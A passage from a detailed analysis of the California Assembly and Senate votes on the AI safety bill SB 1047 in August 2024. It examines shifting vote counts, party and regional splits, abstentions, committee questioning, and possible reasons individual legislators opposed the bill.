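Every total in the table grew after the announcement, because members may add votes later in the day if the outcome stays the same. SB 1047's growth from 41–9 to 48–16 was therefore not irregular. It gained 14 votes, fewer than most of the other bills in the table.

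The pause before the roll closed was unusual. The most likely explanation is that Wood was watching the running total and closed the roll as soon as the bill had enough votes. The canister bill, which was also contested, fits this pattern. Wood gave the invitation five times before closing the roll at 42–14. If SB 1047 had stayed at 40, Bennett could still have asked for a call of the Assembly and looked for one more vote, so the bill was probably not in danger of failing immediately. But its supporters had to wait for their majority, unlike those of the other bills in the table.

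At 41–9, more than four in five of those voting were in favour, but the bill had no votes to spare. The final count of 48–16 lowered that share to three in four and put the bill seven votes above the number it needed. The final total is the better guide to how much support SB 1047 had, although an aye added after a bill has passed is easier to cast than one of the first 41, since it puts the member on record without deciding anything. There is no way to know how many of the last seven would have voted yes if the bill had been stuck at 40, and the Journal lists all 48 names alphabetically, without showing who voted late.

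The later votes also split evenly, with seven ayes and seven noes, although ayes had outnumbered noes by more than four to one when the roll closed. This is probably because supporters have to be found and counted before the roll closes, while opponents have no reason to hurry, since not voting hurts a bill just as much as voting against it.

### Five different counts

The official result is 48–16, but reporters and officials also published other counts. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'* (Ghaffary, 2024), a Bloomberg story that Fortune put online about an hour and a half after the vote, gave the result as 41–9, as did LAist. Both accurately reported what Wood had announced, but that figure was out of date within hours. Wiener's office reported a "bipartisan 49-15 vote", and counts of 45–15 and 48–15 also circulated. CalChamber (2024), which had opposed the bill,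 used the official figure in its October record of the session's votes.

Most of these numbers are consistent with a single roll call that went from 41–9 to 45–15, then to 48–15 and 49–15, as more members added their votes over the afternoon. It is less clear when each count was taken. Ghaffary and LAist both quoted Senator Scott Wiener's statement of that day but still printed 41–9, so either they preferred the announced result to the one in the press release, or Wiener's office updated its figure after they had seen the statement.

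The last change in the count, from 49–15 to 48–16, cannot come from added votes, because the number of ayes fell. Both counts total 64, so the simplest explanation is that one member switched from aye to no before the Assembly adjourned. Members were allowed to do this, and the Journal records a change from "Aye" to "No" that day on SB 895, a bill about postsecondary education.

No record confirms that any member changed their vote on SB 1047. The Assembly issued corrected versions of the day's Journal on 19 September and 18 December 2024. Both give the vote as 48–16, with the same names on each side, and neither lists a vote change under the bill. At the end of the session, members lined up to announce their vote changes aloud, and the transcript of that part includes none on SB 1047.

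Neither record is complete, so the lack of any mention of such a change is only limited evidence that none happened. Isaac Bryan announced a change from aye to not voting on SB 918, a social media bill, and the Journal omits him from the ayes without noting the change. The Journal does record the switch on SB 895, but it was not among the changes members announced at the end of the day. Tina McKinnor withdrew "no" votes on two bills that had closed with no votes against them, so she must have added those votes after the roll closed. The Journal shows neither the votes nor their withdrawal. A member could have moved from aye to no on SB 1047 in the same way.

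The same totals could also have resulted from one member changing from aye to not voting while another added a no. Or the press release might have been off by one vote. If the actual count was 48–15, not 49–15, a single late no vote would explain the official result without anyone switching.

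## How Assembly members divided, and why some voted no or did not vote

The final count of 48 to 16 covers 64 of the 79 members in office on 28 August. The other 15 voted neither yes nor no. By party, the roll call in the California State Assembly's Journal breaks down like this:

| Party | Yes | No | No vote recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 | 62 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 | 17 |
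| **All members** | **48** | **16** | **15** | **79** |

The seven Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. The nine with no vote recorded were Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Sabrina Cervantes, Corey Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, Liz Ortega, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua.

Among Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron voted yes. Juan Alanis, Laurie Davies, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover, Jim Patterson, Joe Patterson, Kate Sanchez, Tri Ta and Greg Wallis voted no. Phillip Chen, Megan Dahle, Bill Essayli, Heath Flora, James Gallagher and Tom Lackey had no vote recorded.

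Party mattered, since three in four Democrats voted yes but only two of the 17 Republicans did. The 46 Democratic votes alone would have passed the bill. But three other bills from the same day divided the parties much more cleanly. Each cell gives the number of members who voted yes, voted no and had no vote recorded, in that order.

| Bill | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047 (AI)** | **46 – 7 – 9** | **2 – 9 – 6** |
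| SB 1216 (transport) | 54 – 1 – 7 | 0 – 17 – 0 |
| AB 1840 (housing) | 53 – 1 – 8 | 0 – 17 – 0 |
| AB 828 (water) | 53 – 1 – 8 | 0 – 16 – 1 |

Seven Democrats voted no on SB 1047, compared with one on each of the other three bills (Tina McKinnor on SB 1216, Petrie-Norris on AB 1840 and Bains on AB 828). Nine Democrats had no recorded vote on SB 1047, about the same number as on each of the others. Republicans were also far less united than usual. Nearly half of them voted yes or had no recorded vote on SB 1047, while almost all of them opposed the other three bills.

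Democratic legislators in Sacramento rarely vote no. In April 2024, CalMatters (2024) examined more than a million votes that sitting legislators had cast in committee and on the floor since 2017, and found that Democrats voted no less than 1 percent of the time. Of the 94 Democrats in the two houses, 38 had voted no 20 times or fewer. At that rate, SB 1047 would have drawn at most one Democratic no vote. The average includes many bills that nobody opposed, so it exaggerates the contrast, but the same-day comparison supports the same conclusion.

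Democrats also face some pressure not to vote no. Anthony Rendon, a former Speaker who voted for SB 1047, told a union audience in 2023, in cruder language, that the green button for yes was right 99 percent of the time and that only a jerk pressed the red one for no. That year Bains cast the only Democratic no vote on Governor Newsom's bill to penalise oil companies for excess profits, and Democrats briefly took away one of her committee seats. So the seven Democrats who opposed SB 1047 probably had reasons that mattered to them, though none gave any on the floor.

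### Who was absent and who held back

Two of the 15 members without a recorded vote, Cervantes and Ortega, were absent, and the Journal lists both as on leave because of illness. Ortega was recovering from gallbladder surgery and missed 10 days in the last two weeks of the session, according to an October article by CalMatters (2024). Cervantes had fallen ill after the Democratic National Convention.

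Ortega would probably have voted yes. She sat on the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, whose *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) show her voting for SB 1047 on 18 June, though the text changed a good deal after that. Neither woman's absence is evidence of doubt about the bill.

The other 13 were at work that day. The Assembly took up SB 1187, a tribal housing bill, immediately before SB 1047, and AB 2146, a product safety bill, immediately after. The vote on each was 77 to 0, and every member except Cervantes and Ortega had a vote recorded on both.

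This does not quite prove that all 13 were in the room for SB 1047, because more than 20 of the votes on each of the bills before and after it were added after the roll had closed. A member could have missed all three votes and later added votes on the other two bills. But that member could have added a vote on SB 1047 too, as 14 members did, which makes not voting on it look more deliberate.

Nguyen was present for much of the debate. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2024) shows her presiding from Mathis's speech until she called on Rick Chavez Zbur. Presiding did not prevent a member from voting, since Jim Wood presided during the vote and was one of the 48 ayes.

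It is therefore fair to treat the 13, seven Democrats and six Republicans, as abstentions. A few may still have been oversights, since a member could lose track of one bill on a day with 193 items, but it is much less likely that all 13 lost track of the same well-publicised bill. In 2025 one new member, Anamarie Ávila Farías, set out to vote on every bill and was disappointed to learn that she had missed 22, according to CalMatters' *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting*.

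### What a withheld vote usually means

Withholding a vote is an ordinary way to oppose a bill in California. CalMatters (2024) reported in December that most of the 2,403 bills that died in the 2023–24 session never reached a deciding vote. Only 25 failed because a majority of lawmakers voted no, and another 45 died in a roll call because missing votes counted against them.

In the million-vote analysis, the average Democrat had no vote recorded 4.5 percent of the time and the average Republican about 12 percent. On SB 1047, 15 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans had no vote recorded, roughly three times the average for each party. These rates include members who were ill or away on errands as well as those who chose not to vote.

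Legislators have been fairly open, in general terms, about why they sometimes don't vote. Senator Tom Umberg told CBS News (*Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill*) that not voting is sometimes a polite way to vote no and sometimes a way to kill a bill without taking a recorded stance. Mike Gatto, a former Assembly member, added that some members hold back their votes to get the bill's author to come over and offer them something. He thought the practice cowardly.

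Some also hope to avoid giving an opponent material for a campaign advertisement. Thad Kousser, a political scientist and former legislative staffer, told KPBS (2024) that this was shortsighted.

Five of the 13 who abstained on SB 1047 have spoken about the practice themselves, though not about this bill:

- Essayli, who had the highest rate of missing votes in the legislature, called not voting "a polite 'no'" and said that Democrats punish people who press the red button.
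- Lackey said in 2025 that "sometimes a soft 'no' is called for". He was explaining why he had not voted on a bill about reparations for slavery.
- Gallagher, the Republican leader, said that his members often agree with what a bill is trying to do but have had no part in writing it and don't trust the details.
- Nguyen defended abstaining as the result of "careful judgment" when a member does not fully support a bill.
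- Jackson criticised it. He told CalMatters two months after the SB 1047 vote that the state's problems needed a clear yes or no, even if that upset lobbyists or colleagues. He had abstained on about 2.5 percent of his own votes.

If these members acted on SB 1047 as they say they generally do, Essayli and Lackey opposed it, Nguyen had reservations, and Gallagher may have sympathised with its purpose. Jackson's reason for not voting is harder to infer, and CalMatters' account of his views does not mention the bill.

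Bargaining is a poor explanation for any of the 13, because the final text had not changed since 22 August and there was almost no time left to amend it again. Bains's no vote is consistent with this. In 2025 she told CalMatters that she usually withholds her vote when she dislikes the current version of a bill but thinks the author can still fix it. By 28 August, nobody could fix SB 1047 without risking the deadline. She was describing her general practice, so the match may be a coincidence.

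Wiener was in a weak position to complain about members not voting. In 2023, he and three other Democrats on the Senate Public Safety Committee did not vote on a bill about warnings to convicted fentanyl dealers. The bill failed as a result, even though it had 22 cosponsors from both parties.

### Were the opponents against AI regulation in general?

The members who voted no or did not vote on SB 1047 don't seem to have opposed AI regulation in general. About half an hour before SB 1047 came up, the Assembly voted 73 to 0 to pass SB 942, which required large providers of generative AI to help people tell when a picture, video or recording came from their systems. Of the 16 members who voted against SB 1047, 14 voted for SB 942, and the other two, Bains and Jim Patterson, had no vote recorded. Of the 15 who had no vote recorded on SB 1047, 11 voted for SB 942. The other four, Cervantes and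 Ortega, who were ill, and Chen and Villapudua, had no vote recorded on either bill.

The vote on AB 2355 was similar. The bill, which required political committees to disclose when they used AI to make or substantially alter an advertisement, passed later that afternoon by 75 to 0. All 16 opponents of SB 1047 voted for it, including Bains and Jim Patterson. Its author was Wendy Carrillo, one of the Democrats who abstained on SB 1047. Low cosponsored SB 896, according to Bill Sponsor's *Evan Low*. That bill, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, dealt with the state government's own use of AI.

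These votes show that the opponents did not reject all rules on AI, but they are little evidence of which part of SB 1047 the opponents disliked. A bill about labels requires far less of a company than one about safety testing, outside audits and lawsuits by the attorney general, and it is easy to join a vote that nobody opposes. Both a member who disliked the liability provisions and one who thought catastrophic AI risk was unrealistic would have voted this way.

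Dislike of Wiener is an unlikely explanation either, at least among Democrats. The Assembly passed two of his other bills that afternoon, SB 957 on health data and SB 966 on the companies that manage drug benefits. All seven Democrats who voted against SB 1047 voted for both.

### What the doubters said in committee

The best record of any opponent's views comes from the privacy committee's 18 June hearing on the bill, where three members who later voted no questioned Wiener or the witnesses. None of them attacked the bill outright, and one voted for it that day.

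Irwin, a Democrat from Thousand Oaks, told the committee she had worked a lot on cybersecurity. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), she opens by saying that members had heard about little else for six months. Opponents were calling the bill premature, so she asked Wiener what harm there would be in waiting. Wiener answered that lawmakers had waited on data privacy and social media, and that the result on privacy had been a "complete disaster".

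Irwin also thought the Frontier Model Division, which was still in the bill in June, was a good idea, but she doubted that the state could hire people with the necessary expertise. She suggested giving the division fewer duties or relying more on federal standards. Wiener agreed that hiring was a problem across government and said the state had to be willing to pay for it.

She then asked how long the safety tests would take. Wiener referred the question to Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities and takes no position on legislation. Painter estimated that testing the models of the time would take weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. That would be a single-digit percentage of the cost of training a $100 million model. His estimate is informative about whether the testing was workable,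 but it didn't address liability, which was much of the industry's complaint.

Irwin also asked the opponents what would happen if the bill slowed development. One, a scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company, replied that small firms build on large models and would suffer if those models stopped improving. The scientist had already conceded that the bill would not cover the company's own model. Finally, Irwin asked whether Jay Obernolte, a former Assembly colleague who had moved to Congress, was working on anything similar. Wiener said that he had spoken to Obernolte and that the House majority leader did not expect any significant AI legislation to advance.

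Irwin voted yes in June and no in August, and she appears never to have explained the change in public. Her recorded concerns do little to account for it. The August amendments removed the office she thought the state could not staff, and her question about waiting, still open in August, had not stopped her from voting yes in June. She may have seen the June vote as a way to keep the bill moving while Wiener worked on it, or the later lobbying may have persuaded her. Lofgren, Eshoo, Pelosi and OpenAI came out against the bill in August.

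Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, mainly complained about how little time there had been to review the latest amendments. The day before the hearing, he had seen people outside his office reading them and trying to work out what they did. He told Wiener that nobody else had described the bill to him as a light touch, and he wondered whether the internet would have developed as it did if California had regulated it this way in its early years. But he said that he was not announcing his opposition, that Wiener's aim wasn't "crazy", and that he doubted Congress would ever act.

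Wiener had argued that the bill's liability was much narrower than what developers already faced, because anyone can sue over negligence but only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. In his most pointed question, Patterson asked whether the bill would stop the other lawsuits, and Wiener said it would not. This was a weakness in the argument, since even a narrow new liability adds to the existing one. Steve Bennett made a version of the same argument on the floor in August, and nobody raised Patterson's question again.

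Hoover was the third. He asked the opponents what a better balance would look like, and the weather scientist said the law should punish harmful uses such as fraud and leave the underlying mathematics alone. Hoover then told Wiener they would probably agree that AI carried some inherent risks, and asked him to respond to the criticism. Wiener said he had turned down stronger proposals, including a licence requirement, a right for private citizens to sue, and strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had acted reasonably.

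The committee's three Republicans, Patterson, Hoover and Dixon, did not vote on SB 1047 or SB 942 in June. SB 1047 passed the committee 8 to 0. On the floor in August, all three voted for SB 942 and against SB 1047, so their missing votes in June did not show which bill they would support.

Republican opposition then grew. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 9 to 1 on 2 July, with two members not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The tally doesn't name the voters, but the Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2024) lists nine Democrats and three Republicans as members. All nine Democrats later voted yes on the floor, and all three Republicans, Dixon, Joe Patterson and Sanchez, voted no. The July vote therefore probably also split by party, with one Republican voting no and the other two not voting. The Appropriations Committee voted 11 to 3 for the bill on 15 August, according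 to FastDemocracy's log.

None of the other six Democrats who voted no sat on the privacy or judiciary committees, so they had no chance to question Wiener at those hearings, and none spoke on the floor. Low's vote drew attention because of where his district was, but he seems to have given no public reason for it. The remaining evidence about the six members' reasons is circumstantial: where they came from, what they were running for, and their other votes.

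### Where the votes came from

The table groups members by home town. Some districts cross county lines, but most of the borderline members, such as Wood and Gail Pellerin, voted yes, and their placement makes little difference. Rodriguez, whose district included both Pomona and Chino, is listed under Los Angeles. The last column covers only Democrats, again as yes, no and no vote recorded.

| Region | Counties | Yes | No | No vote recorded | Democrats only |
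|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | The nine counties from Sonoma and Napa to Santa Clara | 13 | 1 | 1 | 13 – 1 – 1 |
| Central Coast | Santa Cruz south to Ventura | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 – 1 – 0 |
| Sacramento and the north | Sacramento, Yolo, Placer and the counties north of them | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 – 1 – 1 |
| San Joaquin Valley | San Joaquin south to Kern | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 – 1 – 1 |
| Los Angeles | Los Angeles | 18 | 1 | 3 | 18 – 1 – 2 |
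| Inland | Riverside, San Bernardino, Imperial | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 – 0 – 2 |
| Orange | Orange | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 – 2 – 1 |
| San Diego | San Diego | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 – 0 – 1 |

Assembly members from the Bay Area and Los Angeles cast 31 of the 48 yes votes. Both regions are heavily Democratic, so party accounts for much of the regional pattern. The vacant seat, formerly Vince Fong's, was in the San Joaquin Valley.

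None of Orange County's eight members voted yes. Five were Republicans, who might have been expected to oppose the bill anyway, but the three Democrats' votes are surprising. Petrie-Norris of Irvine and Valencia of Anaheim voted no, and Quirk-Silva of Fullerton abstained. Local influences, such as business lobbying or conversations among members, may have played a part, but three people are too few to show it, and with a yes from Quirk-Silva the county would look much like Sacramento.

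### Technology companies in the district

Members may have opposed the bill to protect local employers, and Low's vote fits that explanation well. He was the only Bay Area member to vote no, and he represented the 26th district, with his local office in Cupertino, where Apple is based.

Having an AI company nearby was not enough to make a member vote no, since the Bay Area was one of the bill's strongest regions. Marc Berman, whose district included Palo Alto and Google's home city of Mountain View, voted yes, although Google opposed the bill. Ash Kalra and Alex Lee, who represented much of San Jose and the cities around it, also voted yes. So did Matt Haney and Phil Ting, the two members from San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, although Nancy Pelosi and Mayor London Breed had publicly objected to the bill. Most of the Democratic no votes came from places without a comparable concentration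 of AI companies.

The guess could still be right about Low. He may have cared more about local companies than other members did, or heard from different ones. But then the district doesn't explain his vote, because members from similar districts voted the opposite way.

### Campaigns for other offices

Three of the seven Democrats who voted no were on the November ballot for another office: Low and Luz Rivas for Congress, and McCarty for mayor of Sacramento. About five of the 46 Democrats who voted yes were also running for other offices: Laura Friedman for Congress; Tim Grayson, Eloise Gómez Reyes and Akilah Weber for the State Senate; and Brian Maienschein for San Diego city attorney. These candidates made up a much larger share of the Democrats who voted no than of those who voted yes, though more of them voted yes than no.

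Low was running for the congressional seat that Anna Eshoo was leaving, and Rivas for the one that Tony Cárdenas was leaving. Eshoo and Cárdenas had both signed the 15 August letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. Friedman was running for the seat of Adam Schiff, who had not signed it.

This is suggestive, because a candidate hoping to succeed a retiring member of Congress has reasons to avoid contradicting that person in public two months before the election, and might also be thinking about the technology industry's money. But nobody has produced evidence that either consideration influenced Low or Rivas. They may have agreed with the letter, or with the argument that AI safety was a federal matter, which would come naturally to someone hoping to join Congress. With only three candidates, it is also easy to find a connection after the fact, and there would have seemed to be none if one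 of them had voted differently.

### Close elections

Members who expect a tight race might avoid a controversial vote or side with business. Some of the noes and abstentions came from competitive areas. Wallis, for instance, won his seat by 85 votes in 2022.

But Pilar Schiavo, who had beaten a sitting Republican by only about 500 votes in the same year, voted yes. Esmeralda Soria, who held a contested seat in the San Joaquin Valley, also voted yes. Low, McCarty and Rivas came from safely Democratic districts, so they had no need to worry about Republicans. It's also unclear which vote was riskier. Members could find support for either position in the polls, since the Chamber of Commerce's poll went against the bill and others favoured it, and few voters were likely to choose an Assembly member on this issue.

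### Democrats who break ranks more often

Another possibility is that some of these Democrats were more willing than others to vote differently from their colleagues, whatever the subject. The three party-line bills in the earlier table allow a rough test. Leaving out Cervantes and Ortega, 60 Democrats could have voted on them. Sixteen of the 60 voted no or had no vote recorded on at least one of the three.

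Of the 16 Democrats who had failed to support one of the other three bills, seven (44 percent) also failed to support SB 1047, compared with seven (16 percent) of the 44 who had voted yes on all three.

| Votes on the three other bills | Democrats | Yes on SB 1047 | No | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes on all three | 44 | 37 | 3 | 4 |
| Missing or no on at least one | 16 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

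Some of the same names appear in the votes on other bills that day. Valencia, Nguyen and Villapudua withdrew their yes votes on the water bill after the roll closed. Valencia and Rodriguez did the same on a tenancy bill, which Bains opposed. Irwin had no vote recorded on the transport and housing bills. Members like these may have seen SB 1047 as one more bill that placed heavy demands on business, and their decisions may have had little to do with AI.

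This test is crude. Three bills from one afternoon are a small sample of a member's record, some members who missed votes may just have been out of the room, and nine of the 16 who strayed still supported SB 1047. The difference would be much smaller if two or three members moved from one group to the other.

The seven Democrats who voted no fall into two groups based on their votes on the other three bills. Bains, Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Valencia had each declined to support at least one of those bills. Low, McCarty and Rivas had voted with their party on all of them, and were the only members of the seven running for other offices. The first group may have voted no because they were often uneasy with their party's bills, and the second because of other considerations, such as their campaigns. With only seven people, the pattern could be due to chance, and this explanation is a guess without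 an account from at least one of them.

### Donations

Supporters of the bill were quickest to cite money as the explanation, but it is also the hardest explanation to judge. The widely repeated figures were for Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, who could not vote on the bill. Testing the idea on the Assembly would require separate totals of what each of the 79 members received from technology companies and investors, and from unions and other groups that supported the bill.

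A test of whether industry donations explain the votes should compare members who voted yes with those who voted no. If Berman or Haney, who voted yes, had received as much from the industry as Low, the donations would explain very little. Even a clear difference would not show that donations influenced votes, because companies also give to politicians who already agree with them.

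## The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 29 August

On the morning of Thursday, 29 August, less than a day after the Assembly passed SB 1047, the Senate agreed to the Assembly's version. Senator Scott Wiener's office had earlier called this step a "final confirmation vote", but it was less automatic than that sounds, because the bill again needed 21 yes votes and would almost certainly have died without them.

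### What senators could decide

Senators had to accept or refuse the Assembly's amendments as a whole and could not add their own. Refusing would not have restored the version the Senate passed in May, because the Assembly had never agreed to it. The 72-hour rule would have delayed a vote on any newly negotiated wording past Saturday's deadline, so in practice senators, like Assembly members, had to choose between the 22 August text and no bill.

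The vote is therefore weak evidence of what its opponents thought of the amendments. It would be unreasonable to read the noes as objections to these changes, which mostly favoured developers. A no vote formally rejected them, but it was also the only way for senators to show that they wanted one more change to the liability rules.

### Wiener's speech and the count

The bill was item 71 in the Daily File, the Senate's agenda for the day. The agenda had about 90 pages of bills awaiting concurrence and other unfinished business. Steven Bradford, a Democrat from Gardena, was presiding. Wiener's speech was 64 words long.

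According to CalMatters' transcript, he said the Assembly had "significantly narrowed requirements imposed on developers". He mentioned changes to civil penalties, the removal of "certain criminal penalties", simpler rules on injunctions, and the use of an existing agency instead of a new one. Then he asked for an aye vote.

Wiener's account was accurate but incomplete. The criminal penalties were those for perjury. The attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred, and Wiener did not mention that the bill kept its Board of Frontier Models or that compulsory audits would now start earlier.

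Bradford asked whether anyone else wanted to speak, and nobody did. The Senate had taken up 22 bills before SB 1047 that morning, and someone other than the bill's author had spoken on only one of them, which was about collecting rainwater.

Two of SB 1047's opponents spoke on the next bill, SB 1050, which offered restitution to people whose property governments had taken for racist reasons. Roger Niello, a Republican, said he had opposed it earlier because state taxpayers might have had to pay for wrongs done by local governments, but that the Assembly's amendments had dealt with this. Brian Dahle, another Republican, also supported it. In the debate on SB 1047, neither man had said whether its amendments met any of his objections.

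The secretary called the roll, then called the absent members again, and Bradford announced 29 ayes and 9 noes. The official result in FastDemocracy's log is 30 to 9, so one more aye was evidently added after the announcement. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Wiener's office, gives the earlier count and calls the vote bipartisan. The only Republican in favour may therefore have been among the 29, and the late vote may have come from a Democrat, but press releases use "bipartisan" loosely.

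### The roll call

Of the 31 Democrats, 29 voted yes. Josh Becker of Menlo Park voted no, and Dave Min of Irvine had no vote recorded. Scott Wilk of Santa Clarita was the only Republican to vote yes. The other eight Republicans voted no: Marie Alvarado-Gil, Brian Dahle, Shannon Grove, Brian Jones, Janet Nguyen, Roger Niello, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Kelly Seyarto.

The table uses the same regions as the Assembly table and places senators by their home towns in the Daily File. Alvarado-Gil, who came from Jackson in the Sierra foothills, is listed under the San Joaquin Valley because she had a district office in Modesto. The last column shows "yes", "no" and "no vote recorded" for Democrats only.

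| Region | Yes | No | No vote recorded | Democrats only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 – 1 – 0 |
| Central Coast | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 – 0 – 0 |
| Sacramento and the north | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 – 0 – 0 |
| San Joaquin Valley | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 – 0 – 0 |
| Los Angeles | 11 | 0 | 0 | 10 – 0 – 0 |
| Inland | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 – 0 – 0 |
| Orange | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 – 0 – 1 |
| San Diego | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 – 0 – 0 |
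| **All senators** | **30** | **9** | **1** | **29 – 1 – 1** |

None of Orange County's eight Assembly members had voted yes, but Senators Josh Newman of Fullerton and Tom Umberg of Santa Ana both supported the bill. Min of Irvine did not vote. Cottie Petrie-Norris, the Democrat who represented Irvine in the Assembly, had voted no.

Senate Democrats were far more united than Assembly Democrats, 16 of whom, out of 62, had not voted yes. Two of those 16 were ill, and some of the remaining difference probably comes from how the two houses vote. The Senate's secretary reads out each name and then calls again those who didn't answer, so going unrecorded takes a senator more effort. But that can't explain why seven Assembly Democrats voted no and only one Senate Democrat did.

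Democratic senators who had voted for the bill in May would also have had to explain opposing a milder version. They had a reason to stay on good terms with Wiener, a fellow senator who chaired the Senate's budget committee. Either consideration could have helped keep Democrats united, though no senator is on record as having been influenced by them.

### What had changed since May

On 21 May the Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, with no vote recorded for seven senators. LegiScan's tally of that vote gives no names, so the two votes cannot be compared directly for all 40 senators, but the totals limit which senators could have changed their votes.

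Nine senators voted no in August. At most one of them had voted no in May, and at most seven had not voted then, so at least one must have switched from yes to no.

Alvarado-Gil became a Republican in August 2024. Open States' *Vote on ACR 29* (2023) lists her as a Democrat the year before. Counting her as a Democrat, the party had 32 seats in May and the Republicans had eight. In the May vote, 32 senators voted yes and eight did not. The simplest explanation is that every Democrat voted yes and no Republican did. It is possible that a Republican voted yes and a Democrat did not, but the matching totals would then be a coincidence.

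Earlier committee votes support this reading. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows all nine Democrats on the Judiciary Committee voting yes on 2 April and both Republicans not voting. The Appropriations Committee split the same way on 16 May, with five Democrats voting yes and two Republicans not voting. Between those votes, the Governmental Organization Committee approved the bill 11 to 0, with five members not voting. By late August that committee had ten Democrats, five Republicans and a vacant seat. If a Democrat held the vacant seat in April, this vote also followed party lines.

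The Judiciary and Appropriations votes do have names attached, and they show how six senators' recorded positions changed:

| Senator | Spring committee vote | 29 August |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Becker (D) | Yes, 16 May | No |
| Dave Min (D) | Yes, 2 April | No vote recorded |
| Scott Wilk (R) | No vote recorded, 2 April | Yes |
| Roger Niello (R) | No vote recorded, 2 April | No |
| Brian Jones (R) | No vote recorded, 16 May | No |
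| Kelly Seyarto (R) | No vote recorded, 16 May | No |

The nine other Democrats on those two committees voted yes in the spring and again in August.

If the simplest reading of the May vote is right, three senators stopped supporting the bill. Becker and Alvarado-Gil switched from yes to no, and Min, who had voted yes in May, had no recorded vote in August. Wilk, who had not voted yes in May, did so in August. These changes reduced the ayes from 32 to 30. Nearly all the increase in noes came from Republicans who had not voted in May.

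### Why more Republicans voted no on a narrower bill

Votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, but Republican support probably did not collapse over the summer, because there may have been no Republican votes for the bill in May. If the Republicans who did not vote in May were quietly opposed, most Republicans had only become more willing to oppose the bill openly. The Assembly had removed several provisions that businesses disliked, so that shift still needs explaining.

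Timing may be part of the explanation. In May the bill still had to go through the Assembly, so a senator with doubts could wait to see how it changed. By 29 August there were no more changes to wait for. But that was also true when the Assembly voted the day before, and six of its 17 Republicans still did not vote, so timing cannot be the whole explanation.

The opposition had also grown much larger, which gave Republicans who opposed the bill in August more allies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's spring analysis, reproduced by CalMatters, lists 41 organisations in support and nine against. All nine were business groups, such as TechNet and the California Manufacturers and Technology Association, and none was an AI developer. By late August OpenAI, Google and Meta had also objected, as had Pelosi and eight other Democrats in Congress.

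The amendments had also failed to satisfy the business groups. In the spring, their coalition complained that the bill covered "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". The final text partly met that complaint by setting a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, but the California Chamber of Commerce still told Assembly members on 23 August that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. Republicans who took their lead from the Chamber would have had little reason to soften their opposition. The Chamber sent its alert to the Assembly, however, so it is only an indication of what senators were hearing.

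SB 1047 may simply have become an ordinary partisan bill. Before it came up that morning, Bradford had announced results on 21 other bills. Seven of them had drawn between eight and ten noes, including bills on street design (31 to 9), housing (28 to 9) and health insurance (30 to 8). The Senate had nine Republicans, so SB 1047's nine noes look like a routine party-line vote, but Becker, a Democrat, was among them and Wilk, a Republican, was not.

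These explanations are compatible. The summer's lobbying helps explain why Republicans came to oppose the bill more openly, while routine partisanship helps account for how many of them voted the same way. One of the eight noes came from Alvarado-Gil, whose change of party may have mattered more than anything in the bill, but there is no way to tell without an account from her.

Wilk's vote for the bill is the hardest Republican vote to explain. He did not explain it on the floor, and he had not voted for the bill in committee in April. Term limits were about to end his time in the Senate, which might have made it easier to break with his party, but Dahle was also leaving because of term limits and voted no. Wilk may just have found the narrower bill acceptable. If so, he was the only Republican senator whose vote moved in the direction one would expect from the amendments.

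### Becker and his own AI bill

A few minutes before he voted against SB 1047, Becker won a concurrence vote on his own AI labelling bill, SB 942. He told senators that the Assembly had delayed the bill until 2026 and changed it to keep its requirements technically feasible. Nobody spoke against it, and Bradford announced 34 ayes and 2 noes. The Senate had only 31 Democrats, so at least three Republicans must have voted for SB 942, and at least two of those then voted against SB 1047.

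Becker was therefore not opposed to regulating AI companies. He had also voted for SB 1047 in the Appropriations Committee in May, when it still contained the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause. If he had objected mainly to those provisions, he should have found the August version easier to support.

The technology industry's presence in Becker's district may have influenced him. The district covered parts of San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, including Menlo Park, where Meta, which had opposed the bill, has its headquarters. Anna Eshoo, who represented much of the same area in Congress, had signed the letter urging Newsom to veto it. But Dave Cortese of San Jose and Marc Berman, whose Assembly district included Palo Alto and Mountain View, both voted yes despite the industry's presence in their districts.

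A closer parallel to Becker is Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly Democrat who voted for SB 1047 in committee in June and against it on the floor. She also had an AI bill that year, AB 2013, which required developers to publish information about the data they used to train their systems. Both she and Becker wrote disclosure bills and turned against one that added safety duties and lawsuits by the attorney general, perhaps because they thought the state should go no further than disclosure. Senators Bill Dodd and Steve Padilla had also written AI bills that session but voted for SB 1047, although their bills mainly concerned state government's own use and study of the technology.

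Becker did not speak on SB 1047, so the transcript does not settle the question. His Senate website later promoted the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Bills authored by Becker await Newsom approval*, which called Wiener's bill controversial and described two of Becker's own AI measures, the labelling bill and a bill to set up a working group on AI in education. The website added no comment on his vote against Wiener's bill.

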